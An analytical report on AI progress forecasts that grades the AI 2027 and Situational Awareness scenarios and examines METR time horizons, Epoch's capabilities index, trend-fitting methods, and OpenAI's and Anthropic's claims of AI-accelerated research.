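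The formula also assumes that the average pace since April 2025 will continue. By the end of 2025, that average was 65% of the scenario's pace, enough to cover about 5.9 months of the scenario. By mid-August 2026, it was 75%, enough to cover about 12.3 months. Progress between the two gradings was therefore at 87% of the scenario's pace, and at that rate full coding automation would arrive in June 2027. However, the changes to the list make it doubtful that the two gradings are comparable. In February the team instead moved its forecast later because it expected growth in compute and staff to slow. At 65%, the formula alone put the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029, and the adjustment moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

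Dividing by the pace is the wrong correction if an indicator started lower than estimated but is growing as fast as predicted. Uplift may be such a case. If it was nine months behind at the end of 2025 and then grew exactly as predicted, it would stay nine months behind. Its measured pace would rise from zero after nine months to 0.5 after eighteen and 0.75 after thirty-six, even though its growth had not changed. Full coding automation would arrive nine months late, in October 2027, but a forecaster who divided by the 0.5 measured at eighteen months would expect it in October 2028. Distinguishing a fixed delay from a slow pace takes at least two gradings with the same baseline.

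The forecasters' own dates are later than the August 2027 that the formula gives for a 75% pace. In February, Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. By April, Kokotajlo's had moved to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, the medians were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. The forecasters' dates are later partly because the formula stretches the scenario's most likely date and doesn't account for the long tail of later ones. Lifland, for example, gives a 10% chance that full coding automation comes after October 2070.

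Kokotajlo used the pace estimate only to move the model's answer forward by one month. That limited use seems sensible, given how much the estimate depends on the accounting choices.

### Three other methods and how far they agree

The group's main forecast comes from a model of how AI capabilities grow with *effective compute*, meaning training computation adjusted for better algorithms. To get a date from it, the forecasters have to estimate how much effective compute full coding automation requires. Until 2026 they inferred this from time horizons alone. That left large uncertainty, because nobody knows what time horizon would be long enough or how sharply the trend will bend upwards. In August they added methods based on coding uplift and on revenue.

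A simplified version of the uplift method takes only three numbers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference to programmers' speed, so the useful quantity is uplift minus one, which the forecasters assume grows exponentially. If uplift is $u$ today, the doubling time is $d$ and full automation corresponds to an uplift of $U$, the wait is

$$d \times \log_2\frac{U-1}{u-1}.$$

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20. The doubling applies to the uplift minus 1, which must grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which leads to May 2028. A doubling time of three and a half months, which the team derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, would bring the date forward to November 2027. Reducing the current uplift to 1.04, Kokotajlo's approximate lower bound, would push it back to spring 2030. The threshold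 matters less, since raising it to the full model's value of 32 adds under four months.

A reader of the AI Futures Project post objected that no speed-up, however large, shows that AI can work without people. A programmer who works twenty times faster with AI may still supply something the AI cannot. The forecasters' full model assumes that AI will eventually do all coding tasks, because the share it can do follows an S-curve with a ceiling above 100%. They think it unrealistic that people would always be better at some important coding task. That may be right, but the uplift data cannot confirm it.

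The revenue method uses Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests into a single score. The leading AI company's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The forecasters extend this relationship to guess what revenue would accompany full automation. They allow for slower growth than in the past, because revenue also depends on things like profit margins and how much computing power a company reserves for customers.

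All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as some reason for more confidence. How much depends on whether their errors are independent. If three estimates have equally large errors, with standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $\rho$ between each pair, the error of their average has standard deviation

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+2\rho}{3}}.$$

With no correlation, averaging cuts the typical error by 42%. With a correlation of 0.8, it cuts it by only 7%.

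The true correlation is probably high. The same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and all three use the same projection of effective compute, so a mistake in that projection would move every date in the same direction. The forecasters tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, but concede they may have been biased towards their existing views. Lifland did look at the simplified uplift result before choosing uplift figures. Kokotajlo mentions the pace method as a further point of agreement, but its indicators include uplift, revenue and time horizon.

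### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

Until August the group had not settled whether its dates allowed for government action and other deliberate slowdowns. Its supporting documents implied that they did, but some of the forecasters had assumed there would be no slowdowns. The group now forecasts what will happen if progress goes "as fast as is technically feasible", so part of any difference from older forecasts may come from this clarification.

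The condition also changes what a missed date would show. If full coding automation has not arrived by 2030 and nobody has slowed AI down, the forecasts were too early, but if governments have restricted training in the meantime, the forecasts' condition was not met. Solar forecasts had the same problem, because the agency could always reply that policies had changed. To keep the AI forecasts checkable, someone would have to write down in advance what counts as a slowdown and how many months of delay each kind excuses, so that one company postponing a model for two months does not excuse a forecast that is three years off.

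The group published its next update on 10 November, less than three months after the previous one. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this into a 1.7-times speed-up from AI, five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher", a system that could replace a company's whole human research staff, to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given that milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

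The 75% pace in August and the "five months ahead" figure don't conflict, because the 75% averages many indicators since April 2025, while "five months ahead" describes one quantity in one month at one company. That quantity alone can't date full coding automation, which depends on several indicators. It would give a pace multiplier of about 1.26, which the formula converts to a date of August 2026, the same month in which the three forecasters published medians between November 2027 and January 2030.

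The surprise is also evidence about the model. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the model had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November below 4%. If a rival model had put it at 20%, the result would favor the rival by a likelihood ratio of at least five. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion.

One of their new methods keeps only the simulated futures in which the speed-up reaches 1.7 in November 2026. Half of these have a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027. But these futures were very unlikely under the model, so the result relies on the part of the model with the least support. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The speed-up is also uncertain, since at the lower end of METR's range the same conversion gives only about 1.2.

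The writer Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that forecasts should move earlier but thought this one had moved too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and argued that people should have made much of the revision months before. Kokotajlo's dates fit that complaint, since they moved earlier at every update in 2026, although the team's forecasts had moved later during 2025.

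Lifland and colleagues also called for an urgent pause or slowdown in frontier AI development. If that happens, the condition attached to their forecast will not be met, and nobody will be able to score the forecast.

### Verdicts in place of a speed

*Situational Awareness* has no month-by-month path, so it is hard to calculate a pace multiplier for it. Two years after its publication, Edison (2026) sorted its main predictions into four grades in *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard*. A prediction is "on track" if the evidence so far is consistent with it and "wrong" if the evidence contradicts it. It is "open" if the deadline has not passed and the evidence is mixed, and "pending" if it is too early for any evidence.

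| Prediction | Verdict, June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Models outpace college graduates at knowledge work by 2025 or 2026 | On track |
| Effective compute grows about tenfold a year | On track |
| Investment accelerates towards a trillion dollars | On track |
| Open models fade and American companies keep a lasting lead | Wrong |
| AI does the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027 | Open |
| The US government starts its own AGI project in 2027 or 2028 | Open |
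| Intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029 | Pending |
| Superintelligence and a decisive strategic advantage in the 2030s | Pending |

Edison keeps the scorecard up to date on a website and used AI for much of the research and drafting. Edison also stated in advance what would change some of the verdicts. The first prediction will be judged wrong if, by the end of 2026, leading models still cannot complete most entry-level knowledge work without a person tidying up afterwards. The prediction about AI researchers will be judged wrong on 1 January 2028 if no system has automated a "meaningful fraction" of AI research engineering. Edison had not yet defined that phrase and asked readers for suggestions, which is far better than waiting until the deadline to define it. Four of the eight predictions, including those about investment and a government project, have no such condition.

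The condition for effective compute is loose. The "on track" verdict becomes wrong if the next generation of models is more than a factor of ten below the trend line, or if a major company abandons scaling. With a trend of tenfold growth a year, that allows a full year's lag. Two years after the essay, effective compute could have grown tenfold instead of the hundredfold Aschenbrenner predicted, which is 50% of the predicted pace on a logarithmic scale, and the verdict would still be "on track". The AI Futures Project would have reported the same result as a serious lag.

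Readers argued most about open models. Edison estimated that the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max were three to six months behind the best proprietary ones, and much cheaper. Aschenbrenner wanted AI companies to guard their methods and models as national secrets, but secrecy protects little if rivals can offer something similar a few months later.

A commenter replied that the open models were still far behind and that investors clearly expected the leading companies to keep their advantage. Edison accepted that proprietary companies could have a lasting lead even if open models didn't fade, and defended "wrong" only on the narrower wording. The verdict would return to "open" if the gap exceeded about eighteen months for two generations in a row, or if open models had mostly copied proprietary ones and companies found a lasting way to stop the copying. A steady gap of a year would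 leave the verdict at "wrong", which seems harsh when the dispute is about how large a lead has to be.

*AI 2027* put China's best models about six months behind the leader, and in August Kokotajlo's team counted a measured gap of about seven months as a success. Edison's only "wrong" for *Situational Awareness* came from a similar lag. The two scenarios also differed on revenue. OpenAI slightly exceeded *AI 2027*'s figure for the end of 2025, whereas Aschenbrenner had sketched annual AI revenue of $100 billion by mid-2026 and the highest estimate Edison cites is $60 billion. Edison discusses this shortfall below the table but gives it no verdict, so the tally of three on track and one wrong leaves it out.

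### What each kind of grade hides

A verdict omits the size of a miss, and averaging the pace across indicators obscures how the misses are distributed. An average of 75% could mean that every indicator is at 75%, or that half are at 120% and half at 30%. If full automation needs all of them, the slow half will determine when it arrives. Uplift, the indicator closest to the mechanism that drives the scenario, was one of the slowest in both gradings, but it had no extra weight in the average.

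Neither method uses probabilities, and neither does the yearly State of AI Report. The report has graded 69 of its own predictions as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its success rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. That rate is as hard to judge as the old forecasts that Muehlhauser reviewed.

Other people's forecasts provide a rough baseline. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts over eighteen months and found that those from superforecasters, the public, AI experts and Todd's own March 2025 article had all underestimated progress, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. By that standard, a scenario that was about a third too fast did fairly well, and overestimating progress was the less common error.

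Scenario writers who grade their own forecasts know what they meant, which helps when the wording is ambiguous, but they also choose the starting values, the categories and the estimates of things nobody has measured. Kokotajlo's team published its figures and disclosed several unflattering facts, including the drawing error. An outsider could remove much of the remaining doubt by fixing the list and the weights before the next set of data arrives.

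The end of 2026 will be one of the better checkpoints for both scenarios. It is the deadline for Edison's condition on knowledge work. For the same date, *AI 2027* projects a leading company with $55 billion in annualised revenue and a $2.5 trillion valuation, and AI that speeds up AI software research by a factor of 1.9. In February the AI Futures Project guessed that even these results would not make anyone highly confident about whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

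## Time horizons and capability indices: deciding whether AI progress has accelerated

Both scenarios depend on AI progress speeding up before 2030, and people on every side of that question cite the same two charts. One plots the length of tasks AI models can complete, measured in hours of human work. The other combines dozens of tests into a single score. Both lines have been steeper since about 2024. A claim about 2028 to 2033 depends heavily on whether progress jumped once, moved to a faster steady rate or is still accelerating.

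### Task length as a measure of difficulty

Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), with colleagues at METR, defined the 50% *time horizon* as how long people typically take to do tasks that an AI model has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025 the best models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes.

The procedure starts with people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks it has no reliable times and relies on experts' estimates. An AI model then attempts every task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 1 for very short tasks to near 0 for very long ones. If $t$ is the human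 time for a task, $h$ the 50% horizon and $\beta$ the steepness of the curve, the model's chance of success is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

At $t = h$ this is one half. Setting $P$ to 0.8 and solving for $t$ gives the 80% horizon, $h \times 4^{-1/\beta}$, which is always shorter than the 50% horizon. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 14 hours and an 80% horizon of one hour, which implies a $\beta$ of about 0.53. Extending the same curve to 99% gives eight seconds, but the curve is a poor guide that far from the data. METR publishes no 99% figure, because estimating one would require many more tasks, all of them very short.

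A two-hour horizon means that a model has an even chance of success across tasks that take people about two hours, not on each one. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. GPT-5 had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest.

The human times come from people who had never seen the project, so they are closer to a new hire's than to an experienced colleague's. Almost all the tasks are self-contained technical problems that a computer can mark, and METR found that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. A model with a one-month horizon could therefore be far from able to do a month of an employee's job.

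### From seven months to four

The original paper reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and remeasured 14 models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for both task sets, some with 95% intervals.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
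| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The top right figure hardly tests the new tasks, because METR had to reuse its old estimates for the earliest models. The other figures suggest a faster rate. On the new tasks, even the slow end of the interval for progress since 2023 is faster than the long-run average, which already includes the recent models.

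But the middle row also shows how much the estimated doubling time depends on the choice of tasks. With mostly the same models over the same years, new tasks shortened it by a fifth. They lowered the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones.

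The rate for any short period is even noisier. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (August 2025) read the chart as a doubling every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days so far in 2025. Both rates are slower than the doubling every 109 days that METR later calculated from 2024 onwards with the old tasks. Such a figure is based on half a dozen models, so one strong release at the end of the period can shift it by weeks.

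Errors in the measured time humans take to complete each task can shift METR's time horizons substantially, but they have little effect on the doubling time. METR treats each human time as exact, although few people may have attempted the task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included this uncertainty throughout the calculation. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

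If the human times are all too long by the same factor, the line on a logarithmic chart moves up but its slope stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. This could happen if METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler had no data to test. Still, a forecast threshold set in doublings per year is more reliable than one set in hours.

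### When models outgrow the tasks

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models solve nearly all of it, so it can no longer separate a good model from a much better one. METR's tasks were nearly saturated by early 2026. Only 31 of the 228 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, revisits a forecast made on 14 January, when the longest time horizon on record was about five hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, had guessed that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Cotra no longer found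 it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks by December.

The interval is so wide because a 50% point is only easy to estimate with plenty of tasks on both sides of it. Suppose the estimate depended on 20 tasks of 16 hours each, with the steepness from Todd's figures. A model that solved ten would have a horizon of 16 hours. Two more successes, even if they were luck, would raise it to 35 hours and look like a doubling. Solving 15 would give a horizon of 130 hours, and solving all 20 would give no finite estimate.

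In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours and an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. It also posted a notice that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The top of the interval is 6.5 times the bottom, or 2.7 doublings, which is nearly a year of progress at one doubling every 131 days. A chart with these limits could hide a slowdown as easily as an acceleration. Lee (2026) had warned a month earlier, in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, that the chart might soon be obsolete.

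METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that measurement is getting harder. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, while models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement.

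### A single score from many benchmarks

One remedy for saturation is to chain benchmarks together, so that harder ones take over as the easier ones fill up. Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from the statistics of school testing, where it is called item response theory. Each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a steepness $\alpha_b$. The expected score is

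$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}.$$

Epoch AI finds the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.2, models with capabilities of 150, 160 and 170 would score 50%, 88% and 98%. The last ten points of capability add only ten percentage points to the score, so measuring them properly requires a harder benchmark.

The units of Epoch AI's index are arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a score of 150 or a slope of 14 points a year is meaningful only when compared with other scores or slopes. When the index was new, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. A model needs at least four benchmark results to receive a score. Developers can tune their models to well-known benchmarks, which would inflate the index too.

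In an update with data to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate trend lines to the reasoning models and other models that had set a new record on release. The trend for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer and first appeared in September 2024, rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. At five points per doubling of the time horizon, 14 points a year is one doubling every 4.3 months, almost exactly METR's figure of 131 days.

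### Four metrics and eight curves

Two lines on a chart will nearly always fit better than one, so a good fit alone is poor evidence of a break. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, judged curves by how well they predicted data they had not seen. It used four metrics:

- the ECI, extended back to March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index of mathematics benchmarks, including FrontierMath and mock versions of a school competition
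- an index from WeirdML V2, in which a model gets five attempts to submit working machine-learning code and has no outside tools

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each metric. In the table, $y$ is the metric, $t$ is time in years, and the other letters are fitted constants.

| Curve | Form | Growth it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Global line | $a + bt$ | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | Constant within each group, with a possible jump between them |
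| Piecewise line | One line, or two joined at a break | Constant, with at most one change |
| Log-augmented line | $a + t(b + c\ln t)$ | Rising very slowly |
| Quadratic | $a + bt + ct^2$ | Rising by the same amount every year |
| Power law | $a + b(t + t_0)^p$, with $p > 1$ | Rising |
| Exponential | $a + be^{ct}$ | Rising by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbolic | $a + b/(t_0 - t)$ | Infinite at a finite date |

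Epoch AI compared the curves using *expanding-window cross-validation*, which simulates a forecaster who updates as new data arrive. For the ECI, it fitted every curve to the data up to June 2024, predicted the later scores and recorded the errors. It then added one more model to the training data and repeated the process until no data remained. It measured the typical error (the root mean square) at five distances, from the next model to a year ahead, with six months chosen in advance as the main distance. For the other metrics, the first cutoff fell between January 2024 and January 2025.

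Missing a break in a trend can cause large errors. The last model on Epoch AI's line for non-reasoning models is from February 2025. If extended to GPT-5's release that August, the line reaches about 138, while GPT-5 scored 150.

Epoch AI tested how fragile each ranking was by dropping one observation at a time, or a tenth of the data where it used daily values. It counted the top-ranked curve as a best performer, along with any curve that beat it in at least 5% of these trials.

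The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all gave strong evidence that progress had become faster than a single straight line from 2023 would predict. Across the three metrics, fitting separate trends for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models had made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On each individual metric, though, several upward-bending curves also predicted well, and Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate.

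Results on WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single line fitted them best. Epoch AI suggests that companies have not trained models for WeirdML's restricted conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change in trend with much confidence.

The three positive results are weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be, because they all rely heavily on programming and mathematics, and the ECI probably contains some of the same mathematics benchmarks as the mathematics index. Epoch AI also chose the reasoning split with hindsight. A forecaster in June 2024 could not have drawn a line through models that did not exist yet, so the split describes the break well but does not show that anyone could have predicted it.

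### A jump, a steeper line or a rising slope

"AI progress has accelerated" could describe any of three patterns. The table below extends Epoch AI's two lines to the start and end of the window. The last row adds a hypothetical acceleration, in which the slope increases by two points per year each year from January 2027.

| Pattern | ECI, January 2028 | ECI, January 2033 |
|---|---|---|
| Old line, no change | 154 | 186 |
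| One-off jump in September 2024, then the old slope | 158 | 190 |
| Steeper line | 184 | 255 |
| Steeper line with a rising slope | 185 | 291 |

The data already rule out a jump followed by a return to the old slope. That pattern would not reach 158 until January 2028, but GPT-5.4 Pro passed 158 in March 2026.

The last two rows are much harder to separate. In January 2028 they are one point apart, and Epoch AI's 90% band for a new record model at the start of 2027 runs from 166 to 176. Even if the band grew no wider, the rising-slope projection would stay inside it until about the middle of 2029. By 2033 the difference is 36 points, or about seven doublings of the time horizon at the old conversion rate. A forecaster whose forecast depends on a rising slope cannot expect to confirm or refute one of this size from the index before the window opens.

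So far, the index looks more like a straight line. The record rose from 136.6 in September 2024 to 150 in August 2025, or 14.8 points a year, and then to 162.5 in June 2026, or 14.9 points a year. After the 2024 speedup, progress on this index had not accelerated again by June 2026.

### Sixteen hours in March 2026

The same three patterns look more dramatic in hours. Take 16 hours in March 2026 as the starting value, in line with METR's reading for Mythos Preview. There are 22 months from then to January 2028. At one doubling every seven months, that is 3.14 doublings:

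$$16 \times 2^{22/7} \approx 140 \text{ hours}.$$

If the time horizon starts at 16 hours and doubles every 3.5 months (107 days, the fast end of METR's interval since 2023), it doubles 6.29 times in 22 months and reaches about 1,250 hours. If it doubles at that rate for one year and then returns to doubling every 7 months for the remaining 10 months, it reaches $16 \times 2^{12/3.5 + 10/7}$, or about 460 hours.

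| Doubling time from March 2026 | January 2028 | January 2033 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 140 hours (three and a half weeks) | 54,000 hours (27 years) |
| 3.5 months for a year, then 7 months | 460 hours (nearly three months) | 176,000 hours (88 years) |
| 3.5 months | 1,250 hours (seven and a half months) | 180 million hours (90,000 years) |

The conversions assume 40 working hours a week and 2,000 a year. The last column includes tasks that would take a person 27 years and 90,000 years, which are too long to time. This is a reason to expect that the time horizon will stop being a usable indicator during the window, whichever rate is right.

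The slow and fast rates give ranges for 2028 that do not overlap, even though the starting value is uncertain. The slow rate gives at most 490 hours, starting from 55 hours, the top of the interval for Mythos Preview, while the fast rate gives at least 660 hours, starting from the bottom, 8.5 hours. The temporary burst, however, gives anything from 250 to 1,600 hours, which overlaps with both ranges.

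A burst that ends in March 2027 is also hard to distinguish from a permanently faster rate soon afterwards. The two paths are identical up to that month, then diverge by one doubling every seven months. If METR's readings remain as imprecise as the one for Mythos Preview, a single reading could not clearly separate them until about October 2028, though several readings in a row would do so sooner.

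### How far the result depends on the scale

Time horizons have grown exponentially, so they have always curved upwards when plotted in hours. The reported break is a change in the trend of their logarithm, but nobody has shown that equal steps on a logarithmic scale are equally hard for an AI.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tests the assumption that task difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time humans need, by fitting a flexible curve to data from METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Difficulty barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, and the relation is close to a straight line elsewhere. Extending a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

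The frontier crossed the flat stretch at about the time it seemed to speed up. METR puts the time horizon of GPT-4o, from May 2024, at 5 or 6 minutes and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, at 60 minutes, a doubling about every twelve weeks. Some of that speed probably came from the flat stretch being easy to cross. But the frontier did not return afterward to the old rate of one doubling every 196 days. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the horizon grew from 60 to 320 minutes, doubling every 113 days, although the interval for Opus 4.5 is wide.

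The ECI has a more basic version of this problem. Its intervals depend on the assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve. Rescaling the index so that each point above 137 counts for less than half as much would remove the 2024 break without changing how the models rank. The choice of benchmarks could also produce a false break. If newer tests happen to suit reasoning models and separate them sharply, steady progress may look faster once those tests dominate. METR's tasks also range from short, simple actions to long projects, so the two charts could share the same distortion.

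Epoch AI argues that equal steps on the index should be about equally impressive, and that a change in slope indicates a change in speed. This is a reasonable working assumption, but the data cannot confirm it. A forecast can avoid most of this problem by naming a quantity that people care about for its own sake, such as hours of work or revenue. For example, people can check the forecast "The time horizon will exceed 1,000 hours by January 2028" without deciding whether progress accelerated.

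### Frequent releases and checkable tasks

Companies now release models more often, which can be mistaken for faster progress. Opus 4.6 came less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos came two months after that. More releases also give recent months more weight in a fitted trend and make it more likely that a lucky score will set a record.

Epoch AI checked for this by preparing its data in four ways. One version used only record-setting models, another used only the main numbered releases of three companies, a third used the best score available on each day, and the last used daily values interpolated linearly between records. The last version removes most of the effect of timing, because ten small steps and one large step over the same period give nearly the same line. The broad conclusions held in all four. Record-setting models in the ECI data became about 45% more frequent in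 the reasoning era, but the slope more than doubled.

The preference for tasks a computer can check is a more serious limitation. Companies train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and an automatic check rewards success. Code and mathematics suit this kind of training, and they also make convenient benchmarks. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. Newsroom America reports that in METR's latest tests, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

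*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the benchmark trend with tasks AI completes inside OpenAI and Google. Naam used models' ECI scores to estimate METR-style horizons at 80% success. These estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

A ratio of 33 is five doublings, so if it stayed constant, real work would lag the benchmark trend by about 22 months at the 131-day doubling time. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, at very different levels, which fits a fixed delay. However, Naam reports that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations did. If that continues, the delay will keep growing, and the benchmark trend will overstate both the level and the growth rate of time horizons on real work.

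Four months at one company is a short record, and Naam's benchmark figures were converted from the ECI, not measured by METR. Naam also responds to critics who say some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. Even so, the comparison uses the kind of work that most forecasts for 2028 to 2033 are about, and a slow trend in that work should count for more than a fast one on benchmarks.

### Whether the faster rate will last

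In 2024, models began writing out their reasoning, while companies spent more computing power on each answer and made reinforcement learning a larger part of training. Todd notes that Epoch AI had earlier dated the faster trend to the start of that year, months before the first reasoning model. The forecast depends on what caused the faster trend, and the cause is therefore uncertain.

Reinforcement learning could explain a temporary burst of progress. While it used a small share of a company's computing power, the company could scale it up tenfold without building more capacity. Once it uses most of the computing budget, it can grow only as fast as that budget. If this explanation is right, progress should slow at some point even if nothing goes wrong.

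Models have improved more slowly at answering questions without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the time horizon under this condition across 43 benchmarks. GPT-5.5 can answer questions that take people about three minutes, and the horizon has doubled only about once a year since 2019. The questions differ from METR's tasks, so the two rates are not strictly comparable. But the gap suggests that much of the recent speed comes from models writing out longer and better reasoning. That speed would then last only as long as companies keep finding ways to extend the reasoning.

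The evidence of a slowdown is weak so far. In early 2025, Greenblatt thought a large increase in reinforcement learning might push the time horizon to eight hours by that August. The horizon fell short of that, and progress was only somewhat faster than before. But Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours six months later, so the shortfall did not mean the method had stopped producing gains.

Mythos Preview then raised the opposite possibility, that progress had accelerated a second time. On Anthropic's version of the index, it represented about six months of progress in two months. Todd considered four explanations: a fluke, an unusually large increase in training compute, general skills that carry over to ever longer tasks, and AI that was already speeding up Anthropic's research. Only the last two would make the faster pace continue. Todd thought the first two more plausible, partly because Mythos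 cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a much bigger model. A single data point barely changes the best estimate of a trend, and Todd suggested waiting to see whether the next one or two big releases were also above the trend line.

In Epoch AI's data, Claude Fable 5 was half a point above the trend in June 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, both from July, were about two points below it and set no record. All three scores are within the 90% band, so they don't support either a new acceleration or a slowdown. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes faster progress inside one company, based mostly on evidence that the company redacted. That progress is too recent to appear in these scores.

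## OpenAI's 2028 goal and Anthropic's threshold for doubled progress

Public benchmarks measure what finished models can do, but most forecasts of an acceleration before 2033 depend on how much AI speeds up the research behind those models. OpenAI and Anthropic have both made claims about that speed-up. In October 2025, OpenAI set itself two goals: an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold that is met when AI has doubled the pace of progress. By mid-November 2026, OpenAI had announced that it had met its first goal, and Anthropic had announced that it had met its threshold.

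### An intern by September 2026

OpenAI made its announcement on 6 September. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system able to "carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled person several days. Gear Live (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the assessment. The definition also doesn't specify a success rate, so a system that finishes a three-day task one time in five, with a person correcting it along the way, could arguably qualify.

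Much of the evidence is about how heavily researchers use agents. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of running time as a workday. Before June, agents' total running time was less than the total hours people worked. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described the August figure as more than three days of "research output" per human day, but OpenAI had counted running time, which includes hours agents spend on dead ends.

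As an indicator, spending on agents has the same weakness. In mid-August the median researcher used over $600 of AI a day at list prices. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, a sequel OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, put the figure at $2,400.

Success rates are more informative. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Results varied widely by type of work. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

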